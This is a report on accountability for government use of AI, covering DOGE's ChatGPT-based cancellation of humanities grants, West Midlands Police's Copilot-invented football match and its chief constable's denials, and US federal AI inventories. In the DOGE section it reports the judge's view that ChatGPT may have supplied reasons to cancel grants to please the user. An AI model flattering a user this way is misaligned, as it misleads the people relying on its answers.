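**Equal protection.** The Constitution also limits the government's power to treat people differently because of traits such as race or sex. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court held that the cancellations relied on explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and other traits, with no rational connection to a legitimate aim. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported the judge's finding that DOGE had "blatantly used" such traits. The clearest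 evidence is Fox's keyword searches, which included "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour), "Tribal" and "Gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual", according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

ChatGPT had a larger role here because Fox's prompt did not mention race, sex or religion. ChatGPT introduced them when it interpreted "DEI", and DOGE then acted on its answers. For example, it classified a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust as DEI, partly because the film dealt with gender-based violence and would amplify "marginalized voices". Fox agreed under oath, explaining that the project focused on Jewish cultures and the voices of women in them. If only ChatGPT had flagged a grant and there was no such testimony, the argument depends on treating the chatbot's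 reasons as the government's own.

The judge did not decide a fourth claim, that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". This is the usual ground for challenging a federal agency's badly reasoned decision, but the Supreme Court's emergency orders had left it unclear whether she could hear the claim. The court has therefore not ruled on whether an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on answers as poor as the one about plastics.

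### Whether the classification was ChatGPT's or the government's

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to "bring out the context" of the grants and to "inform DEI rationale". McMahon took this as blaming ChatGPT for any discrimination. She rejected the argument in strong terms, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She pointed out that the same excuse would not save lawyers from punishment if their court filings contained citations invented by AI.

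In the words the judge quotes from its brief, the government seems to be making the more common defence that AI merely assisted a person, rather than blaming the chatbot. The Dutch government made much the same defence of OxRec, and Lavingia of his contracts tool. The judge answered this defence too. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had read an answer, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Officials who rely on human review as a defence should therefore expect a court to ask for examples of a person overruling the system.

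The court held that officials cannot avoid responsibility for an AI system's classifications when they chose the system, told it what to look for and acted on the results. That covers many uses of AI in government, but it is less clear how the reasoning would apply if a supplier had written the prompt and the officials had never seen it. They would still have chosen the supplier and acted on the output.

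The ruling does not prohibit agencies from using ChatGPT to sort grants, nor does it require them to define their terms or test the tool first. The judge's comments on how ChatGPT works were not necessary to the result. She wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please the user. Chatbots do tend to tell users what they want to hear, but she cited no test of whether this happened here, and the words "at all" in the prompt could explain most of the answers by themselves. Her ruling does not bind judges in other cases, although they may find it persuasive.

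### How the scholars found out

The scholars could not have learned any of this from their cancellation letters. One version gave the reason that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and said exceptional circumstances made the normal notice impossible. It did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT. If the scholars had sent DOGE a freedom-of-information request, they would have faced the government's argument that DOGE is not an agency and so does not have to answer.

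Even the lawsuit revealed little at first. A court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally relies on the administrative record, meaning all the material the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. But the agency compiles this record itself. The government produced 27 documents, all from NEH. According to McMahon, they contained nothing about the criteria for choosing grants, the keyword searches or the use of AI.

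In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In January the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. It withheld another 96 as confidential, and in February she ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Between 23 and 30 January the scholars' lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald on video. She later found that the government had misrepresented the first record to the court as complete.

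This evidence changed the result. In July 2025 the same judge had ruled that the scholars had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE exceeded its powers. Ten months later, after reviewing the emails and testimony, she decided that claim in their favour.

Discovery worked because the lawyers could ask about one decision and follow up on the answers. A rule requiring agencies to describe their AI systems in advance would have helped only if someone had thought to report Fox's use of a general chatbot. Witnesses, unlike published descriptions, can also be asked what they did not do. Cavanaugh's testimony established that he and Fox had not looked at the applications.

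But discovery is slow, and it requires a lawsuit. The plaintiffs included some of the largest scholarly associations in the country, and they needed nine months to get most of the documents. Someone who loses a small benefit payment could rarely do the same. Discovery also cannot recover records that no longer exist. In February 2026, the scholars asked the court to penalise the government over deleted Signal and text messages.

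The public also benefited, because the associations put the documents and videos online. After a dispute over the videos, the judge let the associations repost them because they showed "public officials acting in their official capacities" (reported in Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*).

### The remedy and the appeal

The court permanently barred the government from "enforcing, implementing, or giving any effect" to the cancellations, as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government must also withdraw the cancellations and may not give the money to anyone else. The ruling also covers grant recipients who did not sue, because the judge certified the case as a class action.

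The judge did not order NEH to pay everyone, and recipients may still have to go to the Court of Federal Claims to enforce a particular payment. Restoring the grants also will not make up for the time lost by some recipients who had arranged their working lives around them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing about a temple theft and the international antiquities trade, says that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job.

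Fox and Cavanaugh face no personal penalty under the ruling because the scholars sued them only in their official capacities, so the orders bind the government. Both men have had to explain their actions under oath and on video, which no one involved in the VA contracts has had to do.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center describes the appeal as still under consideration. In August McMahon ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant money in case the scholars' lawyers are later awarded fees from it; the lawyers had wanted 15%. The scholarly associations' separate appeal over NEH offices and programmes that the government closed was due for argument in May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

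The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In November 2026 it declined to hear a case about University of California research grants that two agencies had tried to cancel because of DEI, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Declining to hear a case does not decide who was right.

### What record a court needs

The existing rule covers AI to some extent. If officials consider a chatbot's answers, those answers are part of the material behind the decision and belong in the administrative record. A judge would also need the prompt, the information the model received, the model's version, and some evidence of what a person did with the output. Without the version, nobody can reliably repeat the exercise, because the same prompt may produce a different answer after an update.

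The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a more ambitious system. He argues that government has long faced a trade-off between capability and accountability, because it needs experts to handle complicated problems, but courts and the public struggle to understand what those experts are doing. He thinks AI could ease this trade-off by helping outsiders search and question large records, if the law changes in three ways.

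Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an official action, documenting its purpose, the version used, and how the agency had evaluated and monitored it. Some updates to a model would also count as changes to the rule it applies. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide which claimants must provide a medical report, and an update doubles the number who must. This changes the policy for claimants even though nobody has rewritten it, so the agency might have to go through the same legal process as for any other rule change.

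Finally, Caputo proposes that courts practise "deference to audit". Judges have often deferred to agencies because of their expertise. Under the proposal, they would instead check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer more to agencies that had.

If Fox had completed a dossier honestly, it would have exposed the weakness of his prompt, because he would have had to write down what he meant by DEI and show how he had tested the answers. Even a small test would probably have turned up mistakes like the one about plastics. An accuracy audit would not have settled the constitutional questions, though, because a tool can accurately identify viewpoints that the government has no right to penalise. An audit can also miss errors that the auditors don't check for, as OxRec's validation missed the swapped formulas.

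A practical objection to dossiers and audits is that they would add to the procedures Caputo himself complains about. He writes that procedures have accumulated until agencies are slow and hard to understand. In his example, changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Opponents of a policy could also sue over any gap in the dossiers or audits.

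He replies that an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system in many decisions, so each decision takes less work. This is convincing for a tool in constant use, like OxRec, but much less so for a prompt written for a single job, because the evaluation would be reused in few later decisions and a person in a hurry has a strong reason to skip the dossier.

A shorter requirement might work better for uses like that. Officials could keep the prompt, the model version, the inputs and the outputs, and note who accepted or rejected each result and why. Fox's spreadsheet already contained the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, so most of the extra work would have been reading them.

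## The false match in West Midlands Police's intelligence briefing

West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, included a football match that never took place, between West Ham United and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, in an intelligence report. The report supported the force's case for keeping Maccabi's supporters out of a match in Birmingham. The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant that ministers credit with saving civil servants time. The chief constable twice told MPs that the force had not used AI, although it had kept enough emails and plans for investigators to trace the error from the original search to the report.

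### From a search to the safety advisory group

Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Police preparing for a visiting club normally look up its earlier matches in a national football intelligence system. They found nothing on Maccabi, probably because nothing had gone wrong. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that Maccabi had played in Britain but the system recorded no incidents.

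The force kept looking, and its chief constable, Craig Guildford, later set out what happened in a letter to the committee (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September, an intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, who draws up the tactical plan for an operation, received the results by email the same day and noted the false match in his plan. The intelligence manager also mentioned it at a meeting of senior officers on 17 September. The match then appeared in a report dated 23 October for Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, in which the police, the council and others advise on event safety.

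The report dated the match to 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day and that he thought Maccabi played a Ukrainian team (Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* quotes the transcript). Copilot may have combined the two matches, but nobody has published the query or its answer.

An officer could have found the mistake by looking up West Ham's results. Mann suggested that a proper intelligence report would have involved calling the Metropolitan Police to ask how Maccabi's supporters had behaved on their supposed visit to London two years earlier. Nobody seems to have done either in the seven weeks between the search and the report.

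### How much the false match mattered

The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, after two spoken briefings from the police and a week before the date on the written report. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the recordings and the later documents for his preliminary findings. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists the false match among the errors in the written report, not in the briefings.

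The group met again on 24 October, after the government pressed for other options. Its chair called this meeting "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place. The false match may therefore have helped to keep the ban, but the group did not rely on it in its original decision.

The police commanders had known about the supposed match for longer, and Cooke points out that the report's errors would have been in their minds when they recommended the ban. But when Copilot produced the match in September, the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took over the operation on 17 October, cited this timing to rebut the MPs' suspicion that officers had gone looking for reasons to ban them. His rebuttal is persuasive about the search. The sentence about West Ham also didn't accuse anyone of violence. It gave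 only the opponent, the competition and the date.

The force changed its mind after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force's written account badly exaggerated that disorder.

| What the police report claimed about Amsterdam | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police gave the figure as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
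| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Supporters seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver. People also damaged other taxis |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the false match. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs, had influenced the police's advice. The clearest example is the river claim, which described an attack on a Maccabi supporter as an attack by Maccabi supporters. The force had already reviewed official Dutch reports that contained the correct version.

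AI may have done more damage through claims about Amsterdam than by inventing a match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (February 2026) says that confidential evidence links some of the main claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query. A letter that the operation's commander sent to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the decision, contained some AI-derived information. The committee does not specify exactly which claims came from Copilot. At least one error seems to have been human, since Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption".

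Investigators know which day Copilot produced the false match, but they can't establish what the Dutch police said in the call that mattered far more. Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands officer took handwritten notes, wrote them up in an email eight days later and threw the notes away.

Other failures did not involve AI. The force had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's supporters, but its evidence to the advisory group focused on the danger from the visitors. The force did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban. In the committee's view, the advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

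An accurate briefing might still have led to a ban, since Cooke agreed the match was high-risk. But the group would then have had to consider whether to exclude people partly because others were threatening them. It might also have looked harder at alternatives, such as bringing supporters in by coach and keeping them away from the city. O'Hara accepted that the police could have managed this.

### What the chief constable told MPs

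Guildford first appeared before the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December 2025, after Mann had told the committee that the West Ham match never happened. Guildford blamed "social media scraping". When an MP asked whether that meant an AI search, he answered, "No, not at all."

The committee recalled Guildford on 6 January and asked again. "We do not use AI," he said, adding that an officer had found nothing in the football system and had "basically googled" it. The chair asked whether this could have been Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search, and O'Hara said that "AI was not used". This account was incomplete but not invented, because the force's football officer had also searched Google.

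The Inspectorate of Constabulary, which Cooke led, forced the correction. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had asked it to examine the force's evidence. It obtained about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. Guildford told the inspectors, as he told MPs, that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. But another interviewee from the force said the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

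Guildford says he learned about Copilot on 9 January. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi Tel* reports that he was preparing material for the inspectorate at the time. He wrote to the committee three days later to correct his evidence. In the letter, quoted in The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error used to justify Maccabi* (2026), he offered a "profound apology" and said he had honestly believed what he had been advised. Cooke's findings came out two days later, on 14 January, so the denial could not have lasted much longer.

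The MPs had twice asked the right question, but they asked senior officers who apparently did not know the answer. The inspectors also spoke to people further down the force. The committee did get a clear denial on the public record, which made the correction hard to avoid or to present as a minor detail.

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, unlike the Australian official who knowingly gave the Ombudsman a false account of the Robodebt advice. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Others in the force knew about the use of AI by 6 January. Guildford had five weeks after the first hearing to find out, and could probably have done so by asking the people who did the research.

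His blanket denial was also risky because the head of a large organisation can rarely be sure which AI tools every employee has used, even when they know which ones it has approved. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises public bodies on AI, warned that the technology had "crept under the radar" through search engines and browser plug-ins (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*).

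### Who faces misconduct allegations

On the day Cooke's findings came out, Mahmood told the House of Commons that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He retired later that month and received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure Over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). Scott Green, who took over as acting chief constable, switched off Copilot across the force. The JC reported that he would not allow AI again until guidelines were in place and he was satisfied with the conclusion of the case.

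The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police in England and Wales, began its own inquiry in January. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had told five people it was investigating their conduct (IOPC, 2026). It named only Guildford.

| Person | Possible finding | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member who researched intelligence | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings |
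| A senior officer who led the work on the report | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and may have misrepresented some information |
| Guildford | Gross misconduct | May have had oversight of the report and failed to ensure that it received enough scrutiny |
| A senior officer who oversaw the operation | Misconduct | Was not diligent enough, and showed a lack of impartiality towards Maccabi's supporters |
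| Another senior officer | Misconduct | Concerns their oversight of the report and a lack of balance in references to the supporters |

These are allegations. The IOPC says there is an "indication" that people may have broken professional standards. It will decide at the end of the investigation whether anyone has a case to answer, and the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC does not appear to have announced any outcome by early December 2026.

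The allegations describe each person's failure narrowly, which divides responsibility much as Thompson recommends. The person who searched could have warned colleagues, the officer who compiled the report could have checked it, and the chief constable could have asked how anyone knew it was right. The staff member therefore faces blame alongside others, whereas the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zones" often faced it alone.

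The allegation against the staff member covers both the search and what happened afterwards. If the IOPC upholds it, police staff who pass on an AI answer may be held responsible for where it is later used. This would encourage people to label AI output and to correct it if they find a mistake. It could also be unfair to someone who emailed a search result to a commander and never saw the final report, so whether it would be fair here depends largely on what the staff member knew and when.

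Whether the report led to the ban may also be disputed. In its announcement, the IOPC said the report presented on 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the advisory group had made the decision eight days earlier.

None of the published allegations concerns what Guildford or O'Hara told Parliament. The consequences of the false account have been political: a critical report by MPs, the home secretary's loss of confidence and Guildford's early departure.

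The notices do not cover the council either. Mahmood told MPs that Birmingham City Council took the decision on the advice of the safety advisory group, which acted on a police recommendation. The job of Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, includes holding the chief constable to account. He had at first stressed that responsibility lay with the advisory group. The committee thought Foster had put defending the chief constable ahead of scrutinising him. The council has commissioned an independent review of the group's procedures.

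### Rules on police use of AI

The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. But the software must have been available on the force's systems, since Green was able to turn it off, and his remarks about needing guidelines suggest that staff had few clear instructions on using it. National professional guidance encouraged online research, which O'Hara told MPs was good practice in planning for public order. Officers who follow that advice may now get an AI-written answer even if they only meant to look for web pages.

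The policing minister listed the national rules in a parliamentary answer of February 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Police*). The National Police Chiefs' Council has an AI "playbook" and a covenant on responsible use that every chief constable has signed. The College of Policing, the professional body, has issued practice guidance and a checklist. Chief constables decide which tools their own forces use. The covenant dates from 2023, before the intelligence manager consulted Copilot.

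These are commitments and guidance, not legislation, and they seem better suited to a planned project, such as buying a new analysis tool, than to one person typing a question into an assistant. An older control, passing information through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, might have helped more. Cooke found that some of the information in the October report had not gone through that structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. But the person who introduced the false match was an intelligence manager, so this control would have worked only if somebody had compared the match with another source.

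It is unclear whether West Midlands Police has since issued its guidelines or restored Copilot. National policy is not moving towards a ban. A government letter, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), cites a January 2026 white paper describing how several forces already use AI to support frontline policing.

### The proposed duty of candour

A bill before Parliament would legally require public officials to be candid with certain investigations. People call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool supporters died and the police covered up their mistakes. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to follow within weeks. It had not become law by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public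 Office (Accountability) Bill*.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty on officials to tell an investigation, without waiting for a request, if they think they have relevant information. They must then give whatever help the investigation directs, even if it damages their own position. Those who fail to comply could face prosecution.

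The duty would apply to public inquiries and coroners' investigations. It would not cover parliamentary committees or police inspections, so it would not have applied to either of the bodies that heard Guildford's denial. Ministers could extend it by regulation, and the government plans to include investigations into police misconduct, such as the IOPC's, according to Vaz in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. Public authorities would also need a code of ethics that deals with candour. This could set out what staff should do when they realise that their chief has given MPs a wrong answer, as some people in West Midlands Police were in a position to do on 6 January.

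The bill would also create an offence of misleading the public. A prosecutor would have to show that an official intended to mislead or was reckless about it, and knew or should have known that the act was seriously improper. The offence may not apply to evidence given to MPs, because parliamentary privilege generally prevents courts from judging what people say in Parliament. If a chief constable repeated the same denial at a press conference, honestly relying on bad advice, a conviction would probably depend on whether the court thought it was reckless not to check.

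## What US agencies must disclose about their AI

When MPs asked the chief constable of West Midlands Police whether his force had used AI, he did not know what his staff had been doing. Civilian agencies in the United States must find out every year how they use AI and publish an inventory. The 2025 inventories contain 3,611 entries in total. They give a good idea of what the government uses AI for, but it is much harder to learn from them whether anyone tested a particular system properly or how its users weigh its results.

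### The law and the two memos

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what they must contain. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memo M-25-21, sets the main rules on how agencies use AI. It replaced a Biden administration memo. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, contracts must let an agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system, and must comply with the safeguards for high-impact AI.

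M-25-21 defines AI to include software that learns from data, however simple, but not software that only follows rules people wrote. That definition would cover OxRec but not Robodebt's income averaging, so a US agency would not have to list a system like Robodebt in its inventory.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic research. They can also withhold an entry if the law allows it, but not to hide waste or avoid embarrassment, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). For 20 common tasks, such as summarising long reports, an agency only has to certify that it uses AI for them, unless a particular use is high-impact. In these certifications, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot without saying how their staff use it. An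 inventory would probably not record a search like the one that misled West Midlands Police.

### When AI counts as high-impact

The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, health and safety, or access to government services. OMB says AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

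Most disputes are about the words "principal basis". An agency using a score like OxRec could argue that the officer makes the judgement and the score is one factor among many. OMB lists purposes for which it presumes AI to be high-impact, including predicting reoffending, diagnosing patients, detecting fraud in government services and screening job applicants. But the presumption applies only to AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so it does not settle such disputes. An official who thinks a system on the list is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them.

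In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), from the federal technology news site FedScoop. That is consistent with OMB's list if a person assesses each applicant, but outsiders can't easily check whether anyone does. The Department of Homeland Security made a similar argument about ELITE, an "enhanced lead" tool from the software company Palantir. FedScoop quotes the department as saying that the tool produces only standardised address data and that this data is not a principal basis for decisions about individuals. But the consequences can be serious if officers act on an address.

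### The safeguards and the ways around them

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. For systems in full use, the public inventory includes agencies' answers to a few questions about these practices, mostly chosen from a list.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What the inventory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results it expects in the real world, by querying the system if it cannot see the code | Whether it has tested |
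| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs, expected benefits and possible harms | Whether it has finished one, and a description of possible impacts |
| Monitoring | Look for faults and harm, including after the system or its use changes | Whether it has a process |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on this system's output | Whether it has established training |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Whether there is a fail-safe |
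| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether it has a process |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | What steps it has taken |

The impact assessment is the most demanding requirement. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. This official resembles the overseer Thompson proposed. But the inventory has no field for the official's name, and agencies can replace the contact's email address with a general one.

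The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and review the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB also expects chief AI officers to promote AI, which gives them a reason to grant waivers.

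Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Reclassifying a system as not high-impact removes all seven requirements. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them.

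### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for high-impact AI, and had to "safely discontinue" any system that did not comply. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant system. OMB can ask for evidence in its reviews, but under a footnote the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system would struggle to enforce the memo in court.

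When FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, the Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every AI use that did not meet the requirements. VA filled in the answers for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and took four others out of use or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot products as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

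Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. It had moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the tool's answers about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the department also removed a traveller identity system from the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted its safeguard answers. But the department moved one airport screening tool into that category and described its safeguards. FedScoop's reports mention no penalty for any late agency.

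### Tracing systems through three inventories

To see that an answer has disappeared from an inventory, a reader has to compare it with the previous year's. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the three releases for 2023 to 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over.

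The hard part was working out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and agencies often changed a system's name. The researchers first matched identical or nearly identical titles within each agency. They then scored the remaining pairs from 0 to 1 for the similarity of their titles, descriptions and bureaus (the offices responsible), and combined the results:

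score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

For example, "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.51 for their titles and 0.18 for their descriptions, which together contribute about 0.40 to the pair's total score. Being in the same bureau would add 0.08. The total of 0.48 was just high enough for one of the researchers to review the pair, and he rejected it. The researchers made 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025 entries from titles and accepted another 170 after review. These 1,332 links cover about 62% of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have dropped the other systems, or renamed or merged them beyond recognition.

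OMB cut the number of columns from 62 to 36. It dropped questions about whether documentation was available and whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. It also dropped questions about how agencies checked for worse performance on some demographic groups, how they told people about the AI, and whether people could opt out. It added questions about operator training and fail-safes.

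In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the linked systems as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 44 of these, or about one in six, were not in the new high-impact category. The two definitions are similar, so the change of category does not obviously explain this. Some of the 44 may have been misclassified in 2024, and 13 other systems moved the opposite way, from affecting neither rights nor safety to high-impact. But agencies labeled 28 of the 44 "not high-impact", which requires no explanation in the inventory, and gave no reason for 18 of those. They labeled the other 16 "presumed high-impact but determined not", which does require an explanation. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries with that label.

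Das and colleagues also found two 2025 entries for PATTERN, which scores the risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, also part of the Justice Department, did not.

In their 2025 answers, agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact systems, or about 41 of 227. This figure does not show how many operators had training. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had left the question blank for all its systems, and without them the share would be about 31%. VA has since filled in its answers. The entries that reported training did not explain what operators learned about interpreting or overriding the AI.

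### How the entry for Hurricane Score changed

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used a tool called Hurricane Score since 2019. It scored people from one to five on the risk that they would abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases. According to its entry, an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

| | 2024 inventory | 2025 inventory |
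|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Country of origin | Listed among the characteristics the model used | Not listed |
| Contesting a result | An established process existed | The law ruled out an appeal |

The later entry also described the score as "one of many factors" in managing a case. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which could have made it fairer, or an official may have filled in the form differently. People may have lost a way to challenge their scores, or may never have had one. The inventory does not explain any of the changes, and somebody who read only the 2025 version would not know that the entry had changed. In July 2026, Homeland Security listed the tool as retired.

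In other cases, answers given one year were missing the next. The 2024 entry for VA's Care Assessment Needs Score listed the medical data it used and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among its inputs. In the 2025 entry, the questions about data and demographic characteristics were blank.

### What auditors found at two agencies

An auditor can ask for the documents behind an agency's answers and look for AI systems missing from its inventory. In December 2024 the IRS, the US tax service, had 107 AI uses on its internal list but only 49 in the public inventory. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126, including 65 that were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries on that list did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency. Its auditors also interviewed officials and found several AI tools for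 building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list. One tool for spotting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear on the list.

IRS managers said that they had checked the quality of the data behind high-impact AI systems. But the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, found that only one of five cases had documents describing the tests, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, but they show why a "yes" in the testing column is weak evidence. The managers may have answered honestly, but without records nobody can tell what they tested or repeat the tests.

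The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact systems already in use. OMB's deadline for agencies to stop using systems without these assessments was seven months earlier.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no AI inventory until March 2026. GAO reported that officials could not say why, because the responsible staff had changed and they had too little documentation. FedScoop notes that the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Its first inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

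Six months later the agency's inspector general found that a pilot using AI to flag possibly fraudulent pandemic loans was missing from that inventory. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed. OMB's list includes detecting fraud in government services, which supports the inspector general's view, though the managers might reply that a flag only starts an investigation. Either way, OMB's instructions require agencies to list pilots. The SBA agreed to create a process for collecting all its AI uses and a better one for identifying high-impact uses.

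Audits take time and cover few agencies. GAO worked on the IRS review for almost two years, and its figures were nine months old when it published them. An audit of one agency would also have missed the pattern that Das and colleagues found by comparing many. The inventories are most useful for deciding what to audit, provided they include the riskiest systems.

### The inspectors general after the dismissals

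Both inspectors general published their criticisms in September 2026, after Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in early 2025, so the dismissals have not ended independent auditing of civilian AI. Their effect on the number of these audits is harder to measure. Some offices have since published fewer reports, but that drop covers reports of every kind, and published reports don't show which audits were never started.

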